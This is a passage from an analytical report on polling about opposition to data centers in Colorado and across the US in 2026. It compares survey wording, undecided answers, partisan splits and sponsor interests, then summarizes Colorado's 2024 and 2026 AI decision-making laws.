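NIMBYism accounts for only a small part of the opposition to data centers in Colorado. The term, from "not in my backyard", is a common explanation for fights over new buildings, and it means that people accept a project in general but don't want to live near it. In the survey, 75% of voters oppose data centers anywhere in the state, and 86% oppose one in their neighborhood. If nearly everyone in the first group is also in the second, then only about 11% of voters object just to a data center near them. The other 75% make up 87% of the neighborhood opponents.

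Opposition was 11 points higher to a data center in voters' own neighborhood than to data centers statewide. That gap understates how much distance matters, because most voters already opposed data centers statewide and couldn't add to the increase. Among the 25% who didn't, 44% opposed one in their own neighborhood.

The national pattern is similar. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports an online survey of 2,702 registered voters from April 3 to 7, 2026. About 53% opposed building data centers across the country, 65% opposed building them locally, and about 74% opposed building them near their homes. By the same arithmetic, about 45% of those who did not oppose data centers nationally opposed them near their homes.

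Someone who opposes data centers both nearby and "anywhere in Colorado" may still be protecting their own household. Xcel's rates are statewide, so a family in Grand Junction could pay more because of a data center in Aurora, 250 miles away. A pollster could separate self-interest from a general objection by asking Coloradans about a data center in Ohio.

### Bans or new rules

Wilson reports that 55% of the voters support bans on data center construction, while 26% want new zoning regulations. Since Magellan asked what a local government should do, the best comparison is with the 82% who oppose a data center in their city or town. At least 27% of voters, about a third of the opponents, are opposed but didn't choose a ban.

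These voters are probably the easiest for a developer to win over. But even if all of them changed sides, 55% would still want a ban.

The 55% support for a ban is much less certain than the 82%. If supporters of a ban were 1.5 times as likely as everyone else to answer Magellan's text message, their true share would be 45%. So it's safe to say that most Colorado voters don't want a data center in their town, but not that most want to ban data centers.

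The choice between bans and rules also depends on how a pollster describes the rules. ARI's *Data Center National Polling* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offered 2,202 registered voters three positions in July:

- 42% said data centers provide benefits but should have to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules that protect residents.
- 29% said the costs outweigh the benefits and communities should limit construction.
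- 14% said communities should support construction.

The other 15% weren't sure. This split is nearly the reverse of Colorado's. Part of the difference may be real, but ARI also told respondents what residents would get from the rules, which the phrase "zoning regulations" doesn't convey. ARI campaigns for stronger rules on AI, so this result suits it. Its headline figure of 71% combines the first two groups, although one accepts data centers and the other mostly doesn't.

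Even friendlier wording drew 91% agreement in an April poll of 800 likely Colorado voters, commissioned by Conservation Colorado (2026), an environmental group that was backing a data center bill. The poll asked whether the state should implement "common-sense rules" to protect ratepayers, communities and natural resources from "unrestricted" growth. Few people would oppose rules described that way, and a voter who wants a total ban could agree too, so the result doesn't measure how many people would accept a data center that followed the rules.

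### Is the opposition really about AI?

Some researchers think people oppose data centers mainly because they dislike AI and the companies behind it. If so, promising to recycle water won't change many minds.

Change Research asked its question in two versions, one describing data centers as powering technologies "such as artificial intelligence (AI)" and the other describing them only as storing information and processing data. When the question mentioned AI, 35% supported national construction and 55% opposed it, compared with 37% and 51% when it didn't. The wording made almost no difference to opposition to construction locally or near home.

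If half the sample saw each version, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.8 points before accounting for weighting, so chance could explain most or all of the 4-point gap. AI could still matter even if the effect is small. By April 2026, many people probably thought of AI as soon as they read "data center", so both halves may have been answering the same question.

*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment by the University of Virginia's National Security Institute that compared data centers with other unpopular facilities. The institute randomly assigned each of 809 American adults to a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill, and asked how they would feel about having that facility within 10 miles of their home. Each person was asked about only one facility, so respondents were not ranking them.

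People liked warehouses most and landfills least. Data centers came third, behind nuclear plants. With only about 200 people per facility, chance differences of up to 10 points are likely, so this survey alone leaves the order of data centers and nuclear plants in doubt. But a Gallup survey from March found the same order, with 71% opposed to an AI data center in their area and 53% opposed to a nuclear plant (Gioino, 2026, *Americans would rather live near a nuclear power plant*).

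The institute also asked how much each facility would benefit respondents, their neighborhood, their town, their state and the country. Data centers ranked last for benefits to the town, although respondents thought data centers would help the country almost as much as nuclear plants would. Data centers were the only facility whose expected benefits grew with distance from home.

People's written comments suggest why. About a third of those who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs without being prompted, always favorably. Of those who considered a data center, 15% mentioned jobs, and one in five of those comments was skeptical, though that is only about six people.

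Respondents also rated how opportunistic each kind of builder was, meaning how willing it would be to break promises, alter facts or hurt the community to get ahead. They rated data center developers the most opportunistic and warehouse builders the least, even though many people associate warehouses with Amazon.

The institute concludes that people are judging the whole AI industry when they judge a data center. In *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*, Kutner (2026) quotes Maura Austin, one of the institute's researchers, as saying that people are "channeling that resistance into data centers."

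That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Random assignment makes the comparison between facilities fair, but the institute couldn't randomly assign people to trust or distrust developers. Someone who opposes a data center because of its noise may call the developer dishonest as a result. And the belief that a data center brings few benefits to a town is about data centers themselves, and is largely correct about permanent jobs.

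The UVA National Security Institute also has an interest in the subject. Its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) starts from the position that US national security will depend on data centers. An institute that wants them built may be more comfortable attributing the opposition to anxiety about AI than to the buildings' real drawbacks.

Seb Wride of the polling firm Public First similarly says the opposition reflects "growing concern about AI in general" as well as concern about water and energy. Wride's explanation appears in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026), which is based on an August survey of 2,007 adults. The publisher, ITIF, is a think tank that technology companies help to fund.

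But concern about AI may not have been growing at the time. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points in about four months, to 61%, while Americans' broader views of AI stayed stable. Those stable views can't easily explain such a sharp rise in opposition. People who already disliked AI may have only recently connected it with data centers, but then something about data centers, such as a local project or a campaign ad, must have prompted the connection.

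An earlier survey also points to ordinary local concerns. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a November 2025 YouGov poll that asked 1,000 Americans about a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a warehouse. Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the poll, found that people judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects, by weighing benefits against burdens. Data centers' effect on local quality of life mattered more than electricity prices.

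Dislike of AI can't explain all of the opposition in Magellan's survey. Since 82% oppose a data center in their city or town and 66% view AI unfavorably, at least 16% of voters oppose a local data center without viewing AI unfavorably. They make up nearly half of the 34% who don't dislike AI. Dislike of AI probably makes many people less willing to accept a data center, but Colorado would still have many opponents without it.

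### Promises that raise support

Several organizations have asked how people would feel about data centers with fewer drawbacks. *What's in It for Me?*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, cites a poll about data centers done "the right way", meaning they would use no water and pass no electricity costs on to other customers. Even then, 43% supported building them in their state and 41% opposed it.

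Texans gave almost the same answer. Cygnal, a firm that polls for Republicans, interviewed 800 likely Texas voters from July 29 to 31 and reported the results in its *Abbott Data Center Plan Memo* (2026). When the question mentioned only the developer's commitments, 46% supported a nearby data center and 45% opposed it. When Cygnal added jobs, school revenue and relief on electricity bills, support rose to 55% and opposition fell to 34%.

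These two polls fit well with the Virginia experiment. Removing the harm produces a rough tie between support and opposition because people still have no particular reason to want the data center, and local benefits give them one.

The environmental advocacy group Climate Power has focused on where data centers get their electricity. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026), a February memo by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, found that voters support data centers that run on clean energy by a 25-point margin and oppose those that run on fossil fuels by 16 points. Another firm, Global Strategy Group, surveyed 2,070 registered voters for Climate Power in April. Climate Power's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) describes these voters as "deeply receptive" to wind and solar power for data centers.

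The table shows support minus opposition in each poll. The first row is the answer without any promise.

| Poll | What the question described | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research | A data center in the local area | about −39 |
| Third Way | No water use, no costs for other customers | +2 |
| Cygnal (Texas) | Commitments from the developer | +1 |
| Cygnal (Texas) | Commitments plus jobs, school revenue and bill relief | +21 |
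| Climate Power | Clean energy | +25 |
| Climate Power | Fossil fuels | −16 |

The rows come from different people, places and months, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much each promise changes opinion. The clean energy result is the most likely to be out of date, because opposition grew a good deal after February. Blue Rose also found that voters expect data centers to be built whatever the community wants. People who believe that may be choosing the less bad kind of data center rather than saying they want one.

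Climate Power wants more wind and solar power, so a finding that clean energy makes data centers popular helps its case with politicians and developers. Cygnal's memo promotes a plan by Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, and says it would help candidates who support it. The numbers can still be accurate, but sponsors choose which promises to test and which results to publish.

Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that AI companies can also soften support for statewide moratoriums on construction by committing to pay the related electricity costs and reduce local environmental harm. This is a much weaker result than majority support for data centers.

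A single promise is unlikely to win over most opponents. In June, the University of Virginia institute asked people whether quality of life, the local economy, AI development, the environment and local resources had each influenced their opinion. Close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said that all five had. The true figure is probably lower, because people often tick every item on a list like this. But a developer who addresses only water use will still face people who object to noise, bills or AI.

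### Does more information help?

The Rainey Center, a center-right think tank, tested eight arguments for data centers by reading each one to voters and asking whether it made them more or less likely to support construction. Arguments about taxes, jobs and inflation did better than one about competition with China.

One of the strongest arguments for data centers was that people had spread "a lot of lies" about them, and that new ones recycle water and bring their own power instead of drawing from the grid. The share of respondents it made more likely to support construction was 37 percentage points higher than the share it made less likely to.

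This is a poor guide to what would happen in Colorado, because the argument isn't true of every new data center. CoreSite's project in Denver takes its electricity from Xcel's grid. If the developer made the argument there, a neighbor could point this out at the first public meeting, which would confirm the suspicion that data center companies alter facts.

The question format also tends to overstate how persuasive the arguments are. People are bad at judging how much a statement has changed their minds, and many say "more likely" just to show that they agree with it. A better test would be to give the argument to a random half of the sample and then ask everyone the same question about support. It would be better still to give some respondents the opponents' reply too.

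### Paying the neighbors

The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults in June, of whom 2,642 either opposed a data center in their area or had no opinion. The institute asked those 2,642 how large a hypothetical one-time tax rebate for every local resident would have to be to win their support.

The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million. The median rose with income, from $10,000 in households making under $75,000 a year to $25,000 in those making between $75,000 and $150,000 and $50,000 in those making more.

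If people meant what they said, $10,000 each would win over half of the non-supporters. Together with the 17% who already supported a data center, they would make a majority of nearly 60%. The institute calculates that this would cost $240 million in a median-sized county. In Denver, which has more than 700,000 people, it would cost over $7 billion.

Four months later, the answers were much less encouraging for developers. Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can’t Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) describes a survey of 2,500 registered voters in early to mid October. Respondents could name the one-time cash payment they would accept for a data center near them, or say that no amount was enough. A majority said no amount was enough. Among the rest, the median was again around $10,000. The average was $146,000 because many people entered $999,999, the highest amount allowed.

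Opinion may have hardened between June and October, but the two surveys also asked different questions. A tax rebate negotiated with the local government sounds more respectable than cash from a developer. Heatmap, a news site that covers energy and climate, also made it easy to choose refusal, and it surveyed registered voters, while the institute surveyed all adults. So the change from a minority to a majority refusing isn't a reliable measure of a trend.

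A real offer is a better test. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint proposed paying residents $10,000 each in connection with a data center project linked to Amazon. The amount matches the median price in both surveys. Heatmap reports that residents compared the offer to a bribe.

One township is not enough evidence to be sure, but there is good reason to expect this reaction. Survey respondents name the price themselves, while in Hazle Township it came from a developer that wanted something. Residents could ask what was wrong with the project if the developer was willing to pay so much.

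Heatmap also argues that the midterm election results were evidence against the idea. In an October 21 post, President Trump had urged companies to pay communities a "dividend", and his party then lost badly to Democrats who had attacked data centers. This evidence is weak because the post came less than two weeks before the vote, and people had many other reasons to vote as they did.

### From a questionnaire to a public meeting

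Trust is probably the main reason support gained in a survey may disappear in a real dispute. When pollsters ask about a data center that uses no water, they ask people to assume that this is true. At a public meeting, residents have only the developer's word for it, at least until there is an enforceable contract.

Suppose that 55% of a town would support a data center whose developer kept its promises, and 25% would support one whose developer didn't. If only 40% of residents believe the promises, and belief is unrelated to their other views, support would be:

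0.40 × 55% + 0.60 × 25% = 37%

These invented numbers show how a clear majority in a poll could shrink to a clear minority in the town. They also suggest that binding terms, such as the minimum bills and deposits in Xcel's proposed tariff, could win more support than better advertising.

When researchers measure opinion before and after an offer, as the Virginia institute did in a separate randomized experiment on types of community investment, the two measurements are usually minutes apart. But a dispute over a real project can last a year or more, and residents hear from opponents throughout.

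Surveys also count everyone equally, but people who care enough to take part have more influence on local politics. In the institute's June survey, 45% of adults strongly opposed a local data center, about two thirds of all opponents. A town council is likely to hear more from them than from neighbors who might have accepted one in exchange for lower taxes.

### Can opinion still change?

Some evidence suggests that the level of opposition depends on what people are asked. In the April survey for Climate Power, 39% of voters viewed data centers favorably, 35% viewed them unfavorably and 26% weren't sure. In the same month, Change Research found that a majority opposed building more of them. Many people apparently have no strong opinion of data centers in general but oppose new construction.

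Many voters also know little about data centers, and opinions formed mostly from the news can change as the coverage changes. In a May survey by Napolitan News Service, 28% of respondents didn't say they knew what a data center is. Blue Rose reported that voters were less aware of data centers in their own communities than of those nationwide.

But more experience with data centers doesn't necessarily make people friendlier to them. Zhang and Siddiki write in *Data centers’ neighbors weigh in on how to manage them* that people in northern Virginia have lived with data centers for many years and still resist new ones. These residents do have specific wishes about how to regulate data centers, which suggests that some would accept more on the right terms.

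The share of people who neither supported nor opposed local construction also fell in Change Research's surveys, from 23% in March 2025 to about 10% in April 2026. Opposition grew quickly over that year, while many people were still undecided. That doesn't show that opinion would move back as easily, because developers now have to persuade people who have already made up their minds.

The most pessimistic view of the industry's chances is Magellan's claim, quoted by KOA, that a fracking well near a school would be easier to defend than a data center. A pollster could test this by asking a random half of a Colorado sample about the well and the other half about a data center, as the Virginia institute did with its four facilities.

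Colorado's history suggests that the oil and gas industry, at least, can win an argument like this. In 2018, after an expensive industry campaign, voters rejected a measure to keep new wells at least 2,500 feet from homes and schools (55% to 45%). AI companies could pay for a similar campaign. But oil and gas companies could point to thousands of existing jobs in Colorado and the taxes they already paid to schools, while most data centers can offer far fewer permanent jobs.

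## Is Colorado more opposed than the rest of the country?

Colorado is probably more opposed to local data centers than the country as a whole, but by less than the headline figures suggest. Magellan found 82% opposed in Colorado, 21 points above the 61% that the Annenberg Public Policy Center found nationally in June and July. Much of that difference probably comes from how the two pollsters asked the question. A reasonable guess for the real gap is 5 to 15 points, but it could be close to zero.

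### Data center polls in 2026

Pollsters asked Americans about nearby data centers many times in 2026, and the share opposed varied widely. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) quotes a CNBC poll in which 63% opposed a nearby data center and 13% supported one. Common Dreams reports the highest national figure, 75%, from an Embold Research poll for Heatmap. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), only half were opposed. The newest result, 57%, comes from Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*.

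Other polls cover single states. San Angelo LIVE!'s *New Polls Show Data Centers Issue is Toxic* (2026) reports the results of a University of Texas survey. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *6 in 10 Pennsylvania voters oppose data center development, new poll finds* (2026) covers Pennsylvania, and KSL's *New polling reveals Utahn's opinions on data centers in their neighborhoods* covers Utah.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Respondents | Data center in question | Opposed | In favor | Neither or unsure |
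|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaherty (Colorado) | Aug. 26–Sept. 2 | 1,389 registered voters, by text | In your city or town | 82% | — | — |
| Change Research | April 3–7 | 2,702 registered voters, online | In your local area | 65% | 25–26% | about 10% |
| UVA National Security Institute | June | about 3,200 adults | In your local area, to support AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | 1,320 adult citizens, mostly online | In your area | 61% | 14% | 25% |
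| San Angelo LIVE! (Texas) | Aug. 5–13 | 1,200 registered voters | In your community | 57% | 30% | 14% |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer (Pennsylvania) | Aug. 17–21 | 760 likely voters | Anywhere in the US, for AI | 60% | — | — |
| Common Dreams (Heatmap) | August | Americans | In your area, for AI | 75% | — | — |
| KSL (Utah) | September | Utahns | In your neighborhood, or leave it as it is | 67% | — | — |
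| Political Wire (CNBC) | October | Voters | Near your home, for AI | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Politico | October | Americans | Within three miles of your home | 50% | — | — |
| Rasmussen Reports | Nov. 15–17 | 1,045 likely voters, phone and online | In your community | 57% | 35% | 8% |

A June poll by Milltown differs greatly from all of these. In it, 38% said they would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose it, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026). The two national polls in the table from about the same time had roughly four opponents for every supporter, so Milltown's result deserves little weight.

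Distance doesn't explain why the national figures vary so much. In polls released in late October, Politico asked about a data center within three miles and CNBC asked about one within ten. People usually object more to closer sites, but Politico found 13 points less opposition than CNBC.

### The effect of undecided answers

The better explanation is how polls handle people without a firm view. A pollster can offer a middle answer such as "neither support nor oppose", offer only "not sure", or leave people to pick a side. A middle answer attracts many people who would lean one way if asked to choose, so it lowers both the share opposed and the share in favor.

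One way to adjust for this is to leave out everyone who didn't take a side. In CNBC's poll, 63% were opposed and 13% were in favor:

63 / (63 + 13) = 83%

So CNBC's 63% becomes 83%, one point above Magellan's figure for Colorado. The same calculation for the other polls in the table gives:

- 81% for the Annenberg Public Policy Center
- 79% for the UVA National Security Institute
- 72% for Change Research
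- 66% for Texas
- 62% for Rasmussen Reports

This adjustment assumes that undecided respondents would split the same way as everyone else. They might not, since many may not care much about data centers. If the 25% who were undecided in Annenberg's survey had split evenly, opposition would have been about 74% instead of 81%.

The comparison with Colorado therefore depends on whether Magellan offered a neutral or unsure answer. Flaherty's overview of the survey doesn't specify this, and Wilson gives only the shares opposed. If Magellan offered one, opposition in Colorado is 21 points above the Annenberg figure. If voters had to choose a side, the fair comparison is with the adjusted figures of 74% to 81%, and the gap falls to between 1 and 8 points.

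Only about 5% of the voters surveyed had neither a favorable nor an unfavorable opinion of AI, a share much more typical of a question with no middle answer. When Annenberg asked about AI's effect on the country and let people say it would be equally positive and negative, 35% chose that answer. Magellan's data center questions probably also lacked a middle answer, although pollsters sometimes change the format within a questionnaire.

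### The closest matches

If Magellan's respondents had no middle answer, the best comparisons are with polls that left few people undecided. Change Research's April survey is one of these, and like Magellan's, it polled registered voters online and asked about several distances. Opposition in Colorado was 17 points higher than in the April survey for a data center in the local area, and about 12 points higher for one near the respondent's home.

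But those polls were almost five months apart, and opposition was rising quickly. In Change Research's surveys, local opposition grew by 13 points in the four months before April. Heatmap's 75% is closer in time to the Colorado survey and leaves a gap of only 7 points. Embold Research, Change Research's nonpartisan arm, conducted the Heatmap poll.

Rasmussen's 57% suggests a much larger gap, even though the poll had few undecided voters and came more than two months after Magellan's survey. Rasmussen's polls often favor Republicans more than other polls do, which may explain why 35% of its respondents supported a local data center. *Surveys* (Lenz, 2026), written in late September for KUNC, a public radio station in northern Colorado, summarized three surveys in which opposition ranged from 60% to 71%. Magellan's figure is also higher than all three.

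Nonresponse bias could explain the smaller estimates of the gap. If opponents were 1.5 times as likely as other voters to answer Magellan's text message, the true figure for Colorado would be 75%, the same as Heatmap's. National polls can have this problem too, though it may be milder in those that use opt-in panels, because people join a panel before they know a survey will be about data centers.

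### How national opinion changed

A year and a half before the Colorado survey, most Americans supported building data centers. Change Research asked registered voters three times about building them at three distances. The table lists the share in favor, then the share opposed.

| Where | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% / 14% | 45% / 42% | 36% / 53% |
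| In the local area | 51% / 26% | 36% / 52% | 25–26% / 65% |
| Near the respondent's home | 37% / 40% | 23% / 64% | 17–18% / 73–74% |

Local opposition rose by 39 points over those 13 months. The undecided share fell by about 13 points, and the share in favor fell by about 25. So undecided people making up their minds can explain only about a third of the increase, and the rest came, on balance, from a loss of support.

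In early 2025, when the change began, most voters told Change Research that they had heard little or nothing about data centers being built in their communities. By the middle of that year, about two thirds had heard at least something about data centers in general, as Meta, Google, Amazon and others started large projects across the country.

Other pollsters found that opposition kept rising in 2026, but they disagree about how fast:

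- Annenberg's figure rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Support fell from 21% to 14%.
- Politico's rose from 28% in January to 50% in October.
- Rasmussen Reports' rose from 52% in July to 57% in November.

In Texas, support hardly changed over the summer. It was 29% in the June poll by the Texas Politics Project and 30% in August.

Campaign advertising probably contributed to the national rise. Using data from the tracking firm AdImpact, Politico counted 579 ads that mentioned data centers in competitive races for Congress and governor. Nearly all were negative, and Democrats ran almost 80% of them.

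Magellan interviewed Colorado voters about two months after the midpoint of Annenberg's survey, so the trend affects the comparison. Annenberg's 61% would have reached 67% by then at its earlier pace of 3 points a month, or 63% or 64% at Rasmussen's slower pace. Timing could therefore account for 2 to 6 points of the 21-point gap.

### Texas, Pennsylvania and Utah

Colorado looks unusual compared with Texas. Texas has eight times as many data centers, by the count from the website Data Center Map, but only 57% of its voters oppose one in their community. The Texas question was very similar to Magellan's. According to Texas Politics Project's *do you support or oppose the construction of a data center* (2026), it asked about construction in the respondent's community without mentioning AI.

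Texas is more Republican than Colorado, and Republicans are less opposed to data centers. However, party explains little of the difference. The University of Colorado Boulder's October survey (Sokhey and colleagues) classified 47% of Colorado residents as Democrats, 35% as Republicans and 18% as independents, counting people who lean toward a party as members of it. If each group had the same views as in Texas, opposition in Colorado would be:

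0.47 × 75% + 0.35 × 43% + 0.18 × 54% = 60%

That is only 3 points above the Texas figure. Excluding the 14% of Texans with no opinion has a larger effect, raising Texas from 57% to 66%. After both adjustments, Colorado would still be more than 10 points higher.

The Inquirer's Pennsylvania poll with the New York Times and Siena University found that 60% opposed building AI data centers anywhere in the United States. That figure shouldn't be compared with Colorado's 82%, because people object less to data centers that may be far away. The most comparable Colorado figure is the 75% who oppose them anywhere in the state. Pennsylvania has more than 100 proposed projects, while Colorado has 17 proposed or under development, so having more projects nearby evidently isn't enough to make a state more opposed.

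Utah may be the most useful comparison, since it borders Colorado and is just as dry. In September, the Deseret News and the Hinckley Institute of Politics polled both Utahns and Americans nationwide. In Utah, 67% would rather keep their neighborhoods as they are than have a data center there, and KSL describes the opposition as stronger in Utah than nationwide. The same project polled both groups, so differences between pollsters are less likely to explain the gap. Utah is also much more Republican than the country, which should have made it less opposed.

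Water is a likely reason for stronger opposition in the Mountain West. In December 2025, Change Research found that 65% of Americans were very concerned about data centers' effect on energy prices, while 51% were very concerned about their effect on water, land and other local resources. Colorado voters were about as likely to say that data centers use too much water (82%) as too much power (83%). The two surveys asked different questions, but Colorado's drought may explain why its voters object to water use about as much as power use.

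### Other polls of Coloradans

In Colorado College's poll of eight Western states, 80% called data centers a threat to water, which is consistent with this explanation. The pollsters interviewed at least 400 registered voters in each state. The interviews took place in January, according to Westword (2026), so Westerners were already worried about water before much of the national rise in opposition. The 80% is for the whole region, but it is so close to Magellan's 82% that Coloradans probably don't differ much from their neighbors on water.

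Two other Colorado results are higher than Magellan's, but neither measures opposition well. Conservation Colorado's *Ninety-one percent of Colorado voters support common-sense rules for data center development* (2026) is based on the April poll with the leading question.

The Federation of American Scientists cites a poll of Larimer County, which includes Fort Collins, where 94% of respondents opposed new data centers. That share is high enough to raise doubts about how the pollster found its respondents. If people could choose to take part, opponents would have had more reason to do so. Fort Collins is a fairly liberal university city, but it would be surprising if it were 12 points more opposed than the state as a whole.

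Colorado looks much like the rest of the country on bans. In Magellan's survey, 55% supported banning construction. More than half of Americans supported a national ban in a Heatmap poll, according to a newspaper column quoted by the political blog Colorado Pols. Even Milltown's June poll, which was unusually favorable to data centers, found 49% in favor of a temporary halt and only 16% against it.

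If Colorado were 20 points more opposed than the country, its support for bans would probably be higher than this. But Magellan gave voters alternatives such as new zoning rules, and some people who would support a ban in a yes-or-no question may have chosen those instead. A pollster would have to ask the same question in both places to find out whether Colorado is more opposed.

### Party and age

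Democrats are more opposed to data centers than Republicans almost everywhere, but the gap varies. The Utah row in the table comes from a spring poll about one large project, Stratos, reported in KSL's *New poll shows Utahns have soured on Box Elder data center*.

| Poll | Democrats opposed | Independents opposed | Republicans opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 69% | 53% | 54% |
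| Change Research (local area) | 73–76% | — | 53–55% |
| San Angelo LIVE! (Texas) | 75% | 54% | 43% |
| KSL (Stratos project in Utah) | nearly 85% | 62% | 36% |

Republicans in Texas and Utah were less opposed than Republicans nationally. In both states, more of them supported a data center than opposed it (45% to 43% in Texas and 45% to 36% in Utah). One reason may be that Republican leaders in those states had promoted the industry. Another is that the Utah question named a particular project, and one in five Republicans there didn't know what they thought of it.

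Politico's July poll, covered in the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*, found a similar partisan divide but lower levels of opposition. In that poll, 53% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 opposed a data center within three miles, compared with 33% of Trump voters.

Most Colorado Republicans probably do oppose a data center in their city or town. Wilson doesn't give the data center results by party, but the total of 82% leaves little room for any large group to be in favor. Republicans made up about 23% of Magellan's sample. For only half of them to be opposed, the share among all other voters would have to be:

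(82 − 0.23 × 50) / 0.77 = 92%

Most of those other voters are unaffiliated, and none of the polls in the table had more than 62% of independents opposed. Colorado's unaffiliated voters aren't quite the same group as those independents, since some lean strongly toward the Democrats, but 92% opposition is still very unlikely.

Colorado Republicans can hold this view and still like AI more than Democrats do. 48% of them have a favorable opinion of AI. CNBC found the same combination among supporters of President Trump's MAGA movement. About 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. But more of them would oppose a data center within ten miles of their home (40%) than would support one (29%).

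Polls differ on whether young people are the most opposed to data centers. Annenberg found 70% of adults under 30 opposed, compared with 57% of those 65 and older. In Pennsylvania, 83% of likely voters aged 18 to 29 were opposed, compared with 71% of those aged 30 to 44 and a smaller share of older voters. But in Navigator's September poll, people aged 55 and over were a little more opposed than average.

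If the first two polls are right, young voters may partly explain Colorado's high figure. Young voters in Magellan's sample were far more negative about AI than young people elsewhere, so they may also have been unusually hostile to data centers.

### Views of AI itself

Coloradans also look more negative than other Americans about AI. In Magellan's Colorado survey, 66% viewed AI unfavorably, compared with 51% in Navigator's national poll in September. Both polls asked about favorability, and undecided answers are less of a problem in this comparison because few people had no opinion, about 5% in Colorado and 7% nationally.

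Utahns were also friendlier to AI than Coloradans. A mid-May Morning Consult poll of 802 registered Utah voters found them fairly evenly split between positive and negative feelings about AI (Deseret News, 2026). Partisan differences between the two states probably explain some of the gap.

Annenberg's survey is another case where a middle answer affects the comparison. It found that 39% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years and 18% expected a positive one, while Colorado's negative share was 66%. Counting only people who gave a positive or negative answer, the negative share is 68% in Annenberg's survey and 69% in Colorado. However, a forecast about the country isn't the same as an opinion of AI, so Navigator's poll is still the better comparison.

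Coloradans and other Americans agree that medicine is where AI is most likely to help. Of 13 areas in Annenberg's survey, medical research was the only one in which more people expected benefits than harm (57% to 16%). In Colorado, 40% expected AI to do good in medicine. Part of the 17-point difference may come from the wording, because Annenberg's "medical research and discoveries" suggests new cures, while the Colorado survey's "medicine" could also mean a chatbot replacing a doctor.

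Low AI use among Magellan's respondents suggests that the sample may have been somewhat more skeptical of AI than Coloradans overall. Only 60% had used AI tools in the previous year, while 79% of Americans in Annenberg's survey had used or interacted with AI in the previous month. Colorado is a well-educated state with a large technology industry, so its residents should use AI at least as much as other Americans. Annenberg's question was broader, since "interacting" with AI could include reading an AI summary above a list of search results, but that may not explain the whole difference.

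If Magellan's sample did include too few AI users, the survey made AI look less popular than it is. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with about 35% of those who had. If the true share of users in Colorado were 79% instead of 60%, the correction would be about 4 points (0.19 × 19), leaving roughly 11 of the 15 points between Colorado and the country.

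The same correction would barely affect the data center results. Annenberg found that 64% of nonusers opposed a local data center, as did 60% of light users and 60% of heavy users.

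## What have Colorado's governments done about AI and data centers?

By early December 2026, Colorado had a new AI law due to take effect in January, but no state law written for data centers. The legislature dropped two competing data center bills in May, so cities and counties have set most of the limits. Much of this happened before Magellan began its survey, but Boulder County's near-total ban, Larimer County's draft rules and the November elections came after it.

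### The 2024 law on AI discrimination

In May 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on how businesses use AI. The law, SB24-205, dealt with algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system treats people worse because of their race, age, disability or another protected characteristic. For example, a hiring program that learns from a company's past decisions might rank women lower if the company has mostly hired men.

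The law covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide important matters such as who gets a job or a loan. Developers of these systems and the companies using them had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a company using such a system was presumed to have taken reasonable care if it did certain things, including:

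- running a risk management program
- completing an impact assessment, a study of the harm the system could do
- checking every year that the system wasn't discriminating
- telling people when AI was a substantial factor in a decision about them
- letting people correct wrong data and appeal to a human where feasible

Governor Jared Polis had doubts about the law from the beginning, and he called for revisions before it took effect (National Law Review, 2026). Many technology companies feared its cost. They warned that it would lead companies to avoid doing business in the state, according to *Colorado Act Legislation*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Legislators postponed the law's start from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

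Pressure also came from outside Colorado, including an executive order from President Trump challenging state AI laws, according to Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm. Elon Musk's company xAI went to court, and on April 27, 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the law (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). By then the law was two months from taking effect, and businesses didn't know whether they would have to comply.

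### The narrower law of 2026

Senators introduced a bill to replace the law, SB26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. Colorado House Democrats credit much of its content to the governor's task force, which had worked on a new framework for six months.

The new law had much more support from legislators than the old one. The final Senate vote was 34–1, compared with 28–7 in 2024, and the House vote was 57–6, compared with 41–22. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the first "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

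SB26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers technology that uses personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output, if that output materially influences a decision about someone's education, job, housing, loan, insurance, health care or public benefits. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out what a company using the technology must do.

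If a warehouse company in Aurora uses software to rank job applicants, it must tell them about the software when they apply. If the ranking leads the company to reject an applicant, it must explain in plain language within 30 days how the software contributed to the decision. The applicant can ask for the personal data used, correct mistakes and request a review by a human.

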